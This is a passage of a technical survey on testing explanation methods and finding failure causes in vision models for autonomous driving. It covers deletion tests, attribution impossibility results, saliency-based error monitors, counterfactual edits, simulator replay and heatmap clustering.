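Deletion tests check more directly whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels. The engineer blacks out pixels in order of their score, highest first, and plots the network's output after each step. If the highest-scoring pixels are the important ones, the output drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a faithful map produces a fast rise and a large area.

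Binder and colleagues found that a deletion-type test can reverse a randomisation test's ranking of attribution methods. When they replaced image patches in order of attribution, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. A team that chose its method by one test would therefore discard the methods that score well on the other.

Object detectors need a modified version because they can find several objects of the same class. If an engineer deletes one battery from a picture of ten, the detector still reports "battery" with high confidence, and the map appears to have failed. Andres and colleagues therefore defined D-Deletion, which follows only the box under study. At each step k it records

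max over j of Oⱼ × [class of j = target class] × [IoU(target, j) > γ]

where Oⱼ and IoU have the same meaning as in D-RISE, each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and γ is a minimum overlap. D-Deletion is the area under the curve of these values, so lower is better.

The modification made a large difference in the battery scenes. For individual batteries, RISE scored 0.77 and D-RISE 0.62 under plain deletion, both poor results because lower is better. Under D-Deletion, RISE scored 0.44 and D-RISE 0.03. Andres and colleagues also measured how much of the image they had to erase before the detection changed. For D-RISE, this was 36% when any battery counted and under 3% when only the battery being explained counted.

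However, D-RISE has some advantage here, because D-Deletion scores its maps using the same masking and nearly the same quantities that D-RISE uses to build them.

A more basic problem is that masked images are unlike anything in the training data. No street photograph contains a pedestrian-shaped black hole. When the score drops, the engineer cannot tell whether the mask removed evidence the network was using or the network is reacting to the mask itself. The score could even rise, because a black rectangle on grey asphalt has sharp, high-contrast edges like those of crosswalk paint. Binder and colleagues, who call such images "outlier-like", filled the gaps with a blurred copy of the picture to make the images less unusual. But a blurred pedestrian keeps much of its colour, so this may leave some of the evidence in place.

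### Strong and weak detections

Deletion scores also depend on how strong the original detection was. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured this using YOLOv8s with the same weights on PIE and JAAD, two datasets of street scenes filmed from moving vehicles. Florez-Zela took 300 detected pedestrians from each dataset, 100 from each third of the confidence range. For each pedestrian, D-RISE made a map of a crop about three times as wide and three times as high as the pedestrian's box, with 2,000 masks in each of five runs. The deletion test then tracked the best overlap with the target box multiplied by confidence. The value of this product before any deletion, called f₀, measures detection strength.

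Much of the apparent difference in faithfulness between weak and strong detections comes from where the deletion curves start. D-Deletion rose with confidence, from 0.083 in the lowest third to 0.200 in the highest for PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 for JAAD. Lower is better, so the maps seem more faithful for weak detections. But D-Deletion also tended to rise with f₀, the curves' starting value. The Spearman correlation between the two, a measure of how closely their rankings agree, was 0.70 for PIE, 0.82 for JAAD and 0.76 for both together.

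The invented detector shows how this happens. Suppose that deleting a feature has the same effect as its being absent. Suppose also that in both scenes the map ranks the person first and the strip of road where the paint is, or would be, second.

| | Person at a crosswalk | Person elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Person deleted | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Person and strip of road deleted | 0.10 | 0.10 |
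| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both rankings are as good as they can be, but the missed pedestrian's map gets half the score, which makes it look twice as faithful. A team that compared successes with failures this way might mistake a difference between the detections for a difference between the explanations, and conclude that its maps are most trustworthy when the detector fails.

Dividing by the starting value, f₀, solves the problem in this example, since both cases then score 0.50, but it works less well with real images. Florez-Zela found the normalised score unstable for very weak detections, where a tiny fluctuation is large relative to f₀. Grouping detections by the detector's reported confidence does not solve the problem either. Within the lowest-confidence third, the correlation with f₀ was still 0.73 for PIE and 0.80 for JAAD. EigenCAM, which makes its map in a single pass from the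 dominant pattern of activity in one layer, showed a similar overall correlation of 0.74, so the cause is probably the deletion test, not D-RISE.

Florez-Zela addressed this by comparing only detections of similar strength. For f₀ between 0.2 and 0.8, D-Deletion was 0.034 to 0.048 higher on PIE than on JAAD, and the differences were statistically significant. By this measure, the same detector and explanation method gave less faithful maps in one set of streets than in the other. A team would therefore have to validate its maps again in each new city.

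This solution is harder to apply to successes and failures, because failed detections are nearly always weak, which leaves few strong ones to match with successes. The audit also contains no complete misses. Of 6,000 labelled pedestrians sampled from each dataset, Florez-Zela excluded 1,614 in PIE and 1,253 in JAAD because the detector had no sufficiently overlapping box for them, even with its confidence threshold lowered to 0.001. The audit does include many detections that an ordinary threshold would discard. In JAAD, a third of the detections had confidences below 0.164, and in a vehicle, those pedestrians would normally count as missed.

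### Different maps for the same output

An attribution map can change while the model's output stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues showing that an attacker can manipulate saliency maps.

One way to test an attribution map is to change the picture slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues used the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that gradients can vanish. Its output is 0.99 at x = 0.99 and 1 at x = 1.01, but its gradient drops from 1 to 0 between them. A ReLU network has many points where the gradient jumps like this, and a small change in the pixels can cross many of them at once, changing the gradient with hardly any effect on the detection.

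Changing the network can also change an attribution map without changing the detector's output. This can happen without any attack, when an engineer makes a routine change to the preprocessing. Suppose one version of a detector receives pixel values from 0 to 1, and another receives the same values minus 0.5, with the constants in its first layer adjusted to compensate. The two versions give identical outputs for every photograph. But for a black pixel with a gradient of −2, multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives 0 in the first version and −0.5 × −2 = 1 in the second. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the engineer leaves the baseline at zero, because zero means black in the first version and mid-grey in the second.

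Masking methods such as D-RISE have a related weakness. Two detectors can agree on every real street scene but respond differently to scenes with black patches, because training does little to constrain those responses. D-RISE would then produce different maps for the two detectors. A supplier could exploit this by training a detector to respond to masked images in a way that produces reassuring maps.

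### From one image to the next

Even if a map correctly shows that the detector relied on the pedestrian in this image, it does not necessarily show whether the detector will find pedestrians in other images. That depends on how the output changes when the input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the best-known methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot show this in general.

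Two versions of the invented detector can have the same attribution for crosswalk paint but respond differently when the paint is worn. Paint contrast ranges from 0 (no paint) to 1 (fresh paint), and a person is always in view. Both detectors score 0.40 without paint and 0.80 with fresh paint. Detector A reaches 0.80 at a contrast of 0.2 and stays there. Detector B stays at 0.40 up to a contrast of 0.95, then climbs to 0.80. If the image has fresh paint and the baseline is the same scene without paint, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both attribute 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 to the paint in both detectors. But when the paint is slightly worn, at a contrast of 0.9, A scores 0.80 and detects the pedestrian, while B scores 0.40 and misses them.

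The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, as for Integrated Gradients, means that the contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output over several baselines. Linearity here means that if the model is a plain sum of functions of one feature each, a feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

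- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range the engineer is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include models that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLUs can do this when the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

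Now take two possible behaviours near the image, such as "the score rises with contrast" and "the score falls with contrast", and any rule that chooses between them from the attribution alone. Call the rule's specificity its worst-case probability of being right when the first behaviour is true, and its sensitivity the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

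A coin toss has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. Two models with opposite behaviours can therefore have the same attribution, and no rule based only on the attribution can tell them apart.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so the map of a given trained detector may still be informative. But an engineer needs some further knowledge about the detector or its training before relying on the map for this purpose. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes, but putting a pedestrian in a different street is too large a change for them to be much help. It does not cover Grad-CAM or D-RISE either, because their scores do not satisfy completeness, but this is not evidence that they are reliable.

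Trained networks could still behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked how well attributions revealed whether the output was sensitive to a feature and which direction of change would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. However, the image experiments treated single pixels as features, while a safety engineer would ask about a whole crosswalk or person. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, but their experiments do not show how well maps work for large regions in practice. They recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times with the feature changed.

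Once a detector is retrained, engineers can infer little about the new version from a reassuring map of the old one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no full ranking of them by importance can be both faithful and stable. Its proof depends on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can rely on different features. In the invented training data, people and crosswalk paint nearly always appear together, so one training run could produce a detector that relies mainly on people and the next could produce one that relies mainly on paint.

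### Whether an odd map warns of an error

A map that highlights the sky could be a useful warning, even if one that highlights the pedestrian may prove little. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor for simulated self-driving cars, based on the idea that unusual maps go with unexpected conditions. It calls its heatmaps attention maps, although they come from explanation methods and are not the attention weights of a transformer. The monitor turns each map into a score, for example by averaging its pixels or by measuring how badly an autoencoder rebuilds it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and it does this badly when the image is unfamiliar. A high score means that the car may be about to misbehave.

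Stocco and colleagues provoked failures with bad weather, poor light and deliberately damaged networks. Their monitor, ThirdEye, predicted 98% of the misbehaviours, up to three seconds in advance. That figure means little without the rate of false alarms, because a monitor that always sounded the alarm would predict 100%.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later compared ThirdEye with monitors that use no maps. One, a deep ensemble, trains several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and raises an alarm when their steering commands disagree. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The test set came from the ThirdEye work and contained more than 70 simulations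 with over 250 failures.

The uncertainty monitors detected 6–15% more failures than ThirdEye and an older monitor that uses only camera images. ThirdEye's detection rate must have been below 98% in this comparison, or such a gain would have been impossible. Deep ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. Stocco and Tonella also worked on ThirdEye, so a rival's bias can't explain the result. The comparison covers only lane keeping in a fairly simple simulator, so it is not direct evidence about missed pedestrians.

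The most careful test of the idea comes from medicine. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and the other was a vision transformer. They evaluated both on NIH images held back from training and on images from Stanford and Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. For each map they calculated the "enrichment", which is the share of attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A uniform map scores 1. They fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

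1. For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps of false positives are less concentrated on the chest than maps of true positives.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's own confidence improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

The convolutional network's results supported the first hypothesis. Its maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and were not more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's results did not support the hypothesis, because its maps were more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others.

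For the other two hypotheses, Chapagai and colleagues used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. The results below are for the convolutional network's positive findings. The confidence margin is the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold.

| Hospital | Enrichment alone | Confidence margin alone | Change from adding enrichment to confidence |
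|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment identified errors clearly only in Hanoi, where it still did worse than the margin. For the transformer, it was slightly better than chance at NIH (0.524) and uninformative elsewhere. The second hypothesis therefore had only patchy support, and the third had none. The data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any of the hospitals.

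Adding enrichment made error detection worse in Hanoi because the relationship between enrichment and error had reversed. At NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, so the combined detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. But in Hanoi, those predictions were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal reflects a different mix of diseases, and the NIH labels, which came from written reports, are also noisy. A robot maker would face a similar problem, because the mix of objects and errors varies between cities and isn't known in advance.

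Both networks had passed the model-randomisation test, so their maps did depend on what the networks had learned. The maps still failed as warnings because a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. Likewise, if a detector mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian, the map will probably fall on the lamp post, inside the bounding box.

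Enrichment is a coarse measure, though. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive findings had a map less concentrated on the chest than a uniform one, so enrichment can hardly detect a map that falls on the wrong part of a lung. A finer summary of the maps might do better, but Chapagai and colleagues tested no others. For now, the evidence favours confidence and uncertainty as warning signals, both in the X-ray study and in the simulated cars.

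### Detecting a failure and explaining it

A monitor can work without identifying the cause of an error, as long as its alarms coincide with errors. When the members of a deep ensemble disagree, the car can slow down or hand over control, but the disagreement does not show whether snow, darkness or a damaged network is responsible. ThirdEye uses explanations but has the same limitation, because it reduces each map to a single number. An engineer could go back to the map behind an alarm, but would then need to establish that the map was faithful.

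A correct explanation can also be useless for flagging errors. In the X-ray study, the convolutional network's maps for missed diseases were more concentrated on the chest than its maps for correct negatives. In the missed cases, the evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold. This helps explain the errors, but the confidence margin already detected them with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84.

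The hypothetical detector relies on crosswalk paint both when it finds the pedestrian and when it misses him, so a faithful explanation of that reliance would not by itself distinguish the two cases. The missed pedestrian's score of 0.40 does distinguish them, and a vehicle could slow down in response. But the score doesn't identify the cause of the miss, because dark clothing could also have produced a score of 0.40.

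## Finding causes by changing the input

An engineer who suspects that the missing crosswalk or the pedestrian's dark coat caused the miss can test both by editing the photograph. She adds a crosswalk under the pedestrian's feet in one copy, lightens the coat in another, and runs the detector on both. If only the crosswalk raises the score above 0.50, a lighter coat would not have prevented the miss.

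### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

1. Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where x holds. A team can read from its logs how often the detector finds pedestrians in scenes with crosswalk paint.
2. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when somebody sets x. The team adds paint to every scene, whatever was there before, and counts the detections.
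3. A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), concerns a case that has already happened. Given that the road was bare (x′) and the detector missed the pedestrian (y′), how likely is it that paint (x) would have led to a detection (y)?

Evidence from one level does not settle questions at a higher one. Suppose the logs show that the detector found all 95 pedestrians at crosswalks and none of the 5 elsewhere. The detector might rely on crosswalk paint, or it might ignore the paint and need street lighting. If every crosswalk was lit and every other place was dark, either explanation would fit the logs, and more logs of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions.

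Pearl points out that even an experiment cannot show how the patients who took a drug would have done without it. But if a detector's weights are fixed and it uses no random numbers, an engineer can change one thing in a photograph, run the detector again and get the counterfactual output for that case. Whether the car would have stopped in time depends on speeds, distances and other people's reactions, so the engineer needs a simulator to answer that question.

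### Necessary and sufficient causes

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines two ways a cause can matter. The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. The invented detector involves no chance, so each probability is either 0 or 1 for any single scene.

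| Starting scene | Change | New score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a crosswalk (0.80) | Remove the paint | 0.40 | No |
| Person at a crosswalk (0.80) | Remove the person | 0.30 | No |
| Person elsewhere (0.40) | Add paint | 0.80 | Yes |
| Empty road, no paint (0.10) | Add a person | 0.40 | No |
| Empty road, no paint (0.10) | Add paint | 0.30 | No |

In the detected case, the person and the paint are each necessary for acceptance, since removing either one brings the score below 0.50. Neither is sufficient alone, because adding just one to an empty road doesn't raise the score past the threshold. In the missed case, adding paint is enough because the person is already there. Sufficiency therefore depends on what else is in the scene, and a finding that "paint is sufficient" means little without that information.

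The paint's Shapley value for the missed scene was zero, but the intervention shows that adding the paint would have raised the score by 0.40 and prevented the miss.

The edits show that the detector depends on paint, but not why training produced that dependence or how often people cross away from crosswalks. If 60 in 100 pedestrians do, the detector's success rate falls from 95% on the test set to 40%. The engineer has to get the actual share from traffic counts or driving logs.

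### Searching for the smallest change

The engineer in this example already suspected the paint. A counterfactual search can propose a change when nobody has a suspect. It looks for the altered input x′ that is closest to the original x and flips the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≥ 0.50

Here F is the detector's score and d is a distance measure the engineer chooses. If x consists of the two features "person" and "paint", the search adds the paint. But when x consists of pixels, the smallest change is often a faint noise pattern that no human would notice. The noise flips the output, but the engineer learns nothing about crosswalks from it.

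Researchers therefore use generative models to restrict the search to realistic images. According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in steps, suppress the high-frequency patterns that spoil simpler searches. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between researchers in Rennes and the carmaker Stellantis, uses a related technique called flow matching. A network computes the direction in which to change the pixels so that the source image becomes one of the target class. The paper reports more realistic images and more reliable class changes than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, with less computation.

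CounterFlow targets only a class, but explaining a missed pedestrian requires a target that also specifies a location. A realistic generated image can also combine several changes. If it has both a crosswalk and a lighter coat, the engineer has to undo them one at a time to find out which mattered.

### Removing objects from real photographs

Editing named objects avoids that mixture. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, took 210 street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and used a generative editor to remove one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background. This gave them 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They ran each pair through Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from Nvidia that outputs a set of randomly sampled future paths. For each removed object they measured

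AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄′ₜ − p̄ₜ‖

where p̄ₜ is the average predicted position at time step t for the original image, p̄′ₜ is the same for the edited image, and T is the number of steps. AD is therefore the average distance, in metres, by which the planned path moved.

Most of the average results for each object type look sensible. Removing a bus moved the path by an average of 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light had a larger effect than removing a green one (0.76 metres against 0.23), although the colour was identifiable for only 119 of the 531 lights. But in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and removing a fire hydrant moved the path by an average of 0.54 metres across 17 hydrants, more than removing a person.

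The results for individual objects, which an engineer would need when investigating one missed pedestrian, were unstable. When the runs were repeated with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank within the scene, and about 40% of those ranked in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. The instability could also come from random variation in the sampled paths. Repeated runs on the unedited image would show how much the path varies when the input stays the same.

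Other researchers have applied object removal to models that write reasons for their actions, to check whether the reasons and the actions change together.

### Re-running the scene in a simulator

In a simulator, an engineer can control the scene exactly and see whether the crash still happens after a change, whereas an edited photograph shows only how one output changes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one visual concept, because no dataset of traffic scenes had them.

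Two tools use replay to diagnose whole accidents involving Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a tool that replays the recorded movements of other road users, changes their behaviour or the map, and looks for the misconfiguration that caused the accident. *ACAV* (2024) describes a tool that searches recordings of simulated accidents for the events that caused them. Its evaluation included 1,206 recordings from versions of Apollo with deliberately inserted faults, so the correct answer was known. The tool identified the causal events in 96% of accidents triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors. These rates do not cover missed detections, which happen before prediction and planning.

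*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most developed account of necessary and sufficient causes in this setting. It studies a simulated car that hits an obstacle on a track. It treats the car's neural controller as a black box and gives each obstacle a variable that is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is removed. The outcome variable O is 1 if the car fails in the same way as in the original run, which here means hitting the same obstacle.

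- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when placed on an otherwise empty track.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original track changes the outcome.

"Minimal" means that no smaller subset would work. In one of their examples, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are sufficient for the crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, although they could not cause the crash by themselves. Sufficient explanations help engineers reproduce a rare failure, and necessary ones help them avoid it.

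Testing every set of obstacles is too slow, so the algorithm first estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility. This is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle, or 0 if there is none. The search then runs as follows:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles that the car observed, and re-run the simulation for each set. The main experiments used 50 such runs.
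2. Keep the sets that changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller successful set.
3. Give each obstacle in a remaining set of size k a score of 1/k, keeping its highest score.
4. Remove obstacles from the original scene in order of score, one after another, until the outcome changes.
5. Search within the removed obstacles for a smaller set that also works.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 track configurations in LiteRacer, a simple simulator, and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic one. Each configuration had 100 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles. They did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car hit, since that would trivially prevent the crash. The algorithm needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the difference varied. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles it took 60 runs instead of 264, while on MetaDrive's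 curved track with 19 obstacles it took 324 instead of 340.

They also used necessary explanations to find a nearby scene without the original crash, by moving only the obstacles in the explanation. They compared this method with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system from passed and failed runs. With 400 runs per crash, their method succeeded most often in MetaDrive. In LiteRacer, both their method and random search always succeeded. Their method's clearer advantage was that it changed the scene less. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search.

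Obstacles count as a necessary explanation if removing them stops the car from failing in the same way, even if it then hits a different obstacle. An engineer using the explanation to guide a repair must therefore still check that the car reaches the end of the track. Because the method's only variables are obstacles, it can show that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered, but not whether the network failed to detect something or detected everything and steered badly.

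Removing obstacles, like masking with D-RISE, cannot reveal that a failure was caused by something missing. In the scene where the invented detector misses a person, that person is the only object to remove, and removing them ends the failure as trivially as removing the obstacle that the car hit. To find the cause, the engineer has to add the missing paint. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by letting obstacles move as well as disappear. It ranks causes by how far the scene has to change rather than by how many obstacles are involved, so shifting two obstacles slightly can count as a smaller change than removing one. Someone has to choose how to measure that change, which would be harder if the variables included glare or clothing as well as position.

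### When interventions contradict the heatmap

Research on game-playing agents gave an early warning about inferring causes from saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 saliency-based claims about agents. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

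They then tested three explanations of this kind on agents trained to play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used a version of the games that let them change the game state directly, such as by moving a ball, so every altered picture was one the game could produce.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so it depended on where the tunnel was.

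In Amidar, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, while the highlighting hardly changed. The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how. Measurements also showed at most a very weak relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although nearer enemies had seemed more salient. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

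The tunnel and enemy experiments measured changes in the map, not in how the agent played. They show that the maps were poor evidence for the explanations, but an agent might still aim at tunnels or avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, which can suggest hypotheses to test by intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that interpretability researchers still often do what Atrey and colleagues criticised, describing associations in the language of interventions and counterfactuals.

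### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A robot that learns by imitation can pick up a spurious cue from the actions it copies. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking very well by using the light. This fails on the road because the light stays off until the car is already braking. A network trained with the dashboard hidden drives better because it has to rely on what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian.

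de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the input in several games and control tasks. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation). A test on recorded driving would have favoured the worse driver.

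The method uses interventions to identify which factors in the input cause the expert's action. Each of the n factors may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. The method trains one network that can act according to any of these graphs, by hiding the factors that the graph leaves out. It then chooses among the graphs either by letting the network drive with different ones and comparing the rewards, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the graphs lead to different actions.

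Later researchers looked for remedies that need fewer resources. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses networks that repeat their previous action, with a method that needs no trial driving during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, then hides them from the network, but tests this only on two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where humans looked to guide the network's training.

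Causal confusion can also arise when a robot learns its goals from human preferences instead of copying actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it in three such robot tasks, even when the system had many preferences to learn from. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee-making robot that always sees the cup beside a bowl during training and learns to locate the cup by the bowl. An engineer could check for this by moving the bowl, just as adding a lit brake light to a picture of an empty road would reveal the driving network's reliance on the light.

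### Unrealistic edits and imperfect simulators

An edit may change more of an image than the engineer intended. A generative editor that adds a crosswalk could also brighten the asphalt or remove a shadow, and the detector might respond to that. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, one that unintentionally alters other relevant things. Panda and colleagues are too confident when they argue that their realistic edits allow them to attribute a change in output to the missing object instead of to editing errors. The editor has to replace a removed bus with an invented background. Their experiment was also unrealistic because they blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image.

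*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) used human evaluation to choose its object-removal method, but human inspection helps only in part because a network may react to editing traces that people cannot see. A control edit is a better safeguard. The engineer uses the editor to repaint the same strip of road as plain asphalt. If the score stays at 0.40, the act of editing did not cause the rise to 0.80. Repeating the test with different editors and styles of crosswalk makes an accidental cause even less likely.

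Simulators have a similar problem on a larger scale, since a network may respond differently to computer-generated streets than to real ones. The simulation should at least reproduce the original failure before anyone changes the scene. Even then, the simulated car could fail for a different reason. Yaacov and colleagues' definitions also assume that only the environment varies, but on a real road, small differences in timing and sensor noise can change the outcome. Engineers can therefore use the simulator to narrow down the possible causes, then test the best candidate physically. For the invented detector, that means laying a strip of crosswalk paint on a test track.

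### Variables nobody thought of

An intervention tests only the factor someone chose to change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose edits to driving scenes, but accepts only those on a fixed list of changes to traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs. Crosswalk paint is not on the list, so this procedure would never expose the invented detector's weakness.

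Smallest-change searches don't need a list of candidate causes, but they can only produce changes that their generative model has learned to draw. Attribution maps and features common to a large group of failures can also suggest candidates. For example, if maps highlighted the stripes under detected pedestrians, engineers would have good reason to test whether the detector depends on the paint. None of these methods guarantees a complete list, but each candidate that passes an intervention test is a confirmed dependence.

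### Several causes at once

Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause if another factor would have produced the same result. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match alone would have started the fire, so testing only whether the forest would have burned without one of the arsonists would wrongly suggest that neither caused it.

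Driving scenes have the same kind of redundancy. Panda and colleagues mention a person on a crosswalk and two red lights, each a reason for the car to stop, so removing one may change nothing. Suppose a variant of the invented detector scores a person at 0.80 if there is crosswalk paint, a kerb ramp or both, and at 0.40 if there is neither. At a crossing with both, removing either one leaves the score at 0.80. The score drops to 0.40 only when both are removed, which shows that the detector depends on them. In the terms of the October 2026 work, the two form one necessary explanation and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

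The solution is to change factors in groups. The number of groups grows quickly, with 524,288 possible subsets for 19 obstacles, so the search algorithms rely on estimates of responsibility. In 32 simulated crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, Elimelech and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient explanations had a median of two to three obstacles. If real failures also have such small sets of causes, testing pairs and triples would find many of them. But several sets may each explain the same failure, and an engineer who stops at the first could retrain the detector to ignore paint and leave it dependent on kerb ramps.

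## Grouping many failures to find common conditions

An intervention can show that crosswalk paint would have prevented one miss, but not how many other misses share that cause or what conditions they occur in. The invented detector missed five of the 100 pedestrians in its test set. Suppose an engineer investigates one of them, a man in a dark coat on a country road, and confirms that adding paint makes the detector find him. The other four misses might have the same cause, or one might have a different cause, such as a parked car half hiding a child.

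Clustering methods group all the recorded failures by similarity, and an engineer then works out what the failures in each group have in common. If a group has a single cause, its size shows how often that cause led to failures in the test set, and its members show some of the conditions under which those failures occurred.

### Clustering heatmaps

The idea of clustering heatmaps goes back to Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. They computed a relevance map for each image of a class and clustered the maps to see which strategies a classifier used. In one cluster of horse images, the relevance was concentrated on a source tag, a line of text that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The classifier labeled these images correctly, so a list of its errors would not have exposed its reliance on the tag.

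Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, clustered the heatmaps of failures instead. They developed their method, HUDD, with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. One of IEE's networks looks at a picture of a driver's eye and assigns the gaze to one of eight directions. HUDD works as follows:

1. It collects the test images that the network got wrong. For each one, layer-wise relevance propagation gives every neuron in the internal layers a relevance score. The eighth layer of AlexNet, the convolutional design behind most of the networks tested, has 169 × 256 = 43,264 scores.
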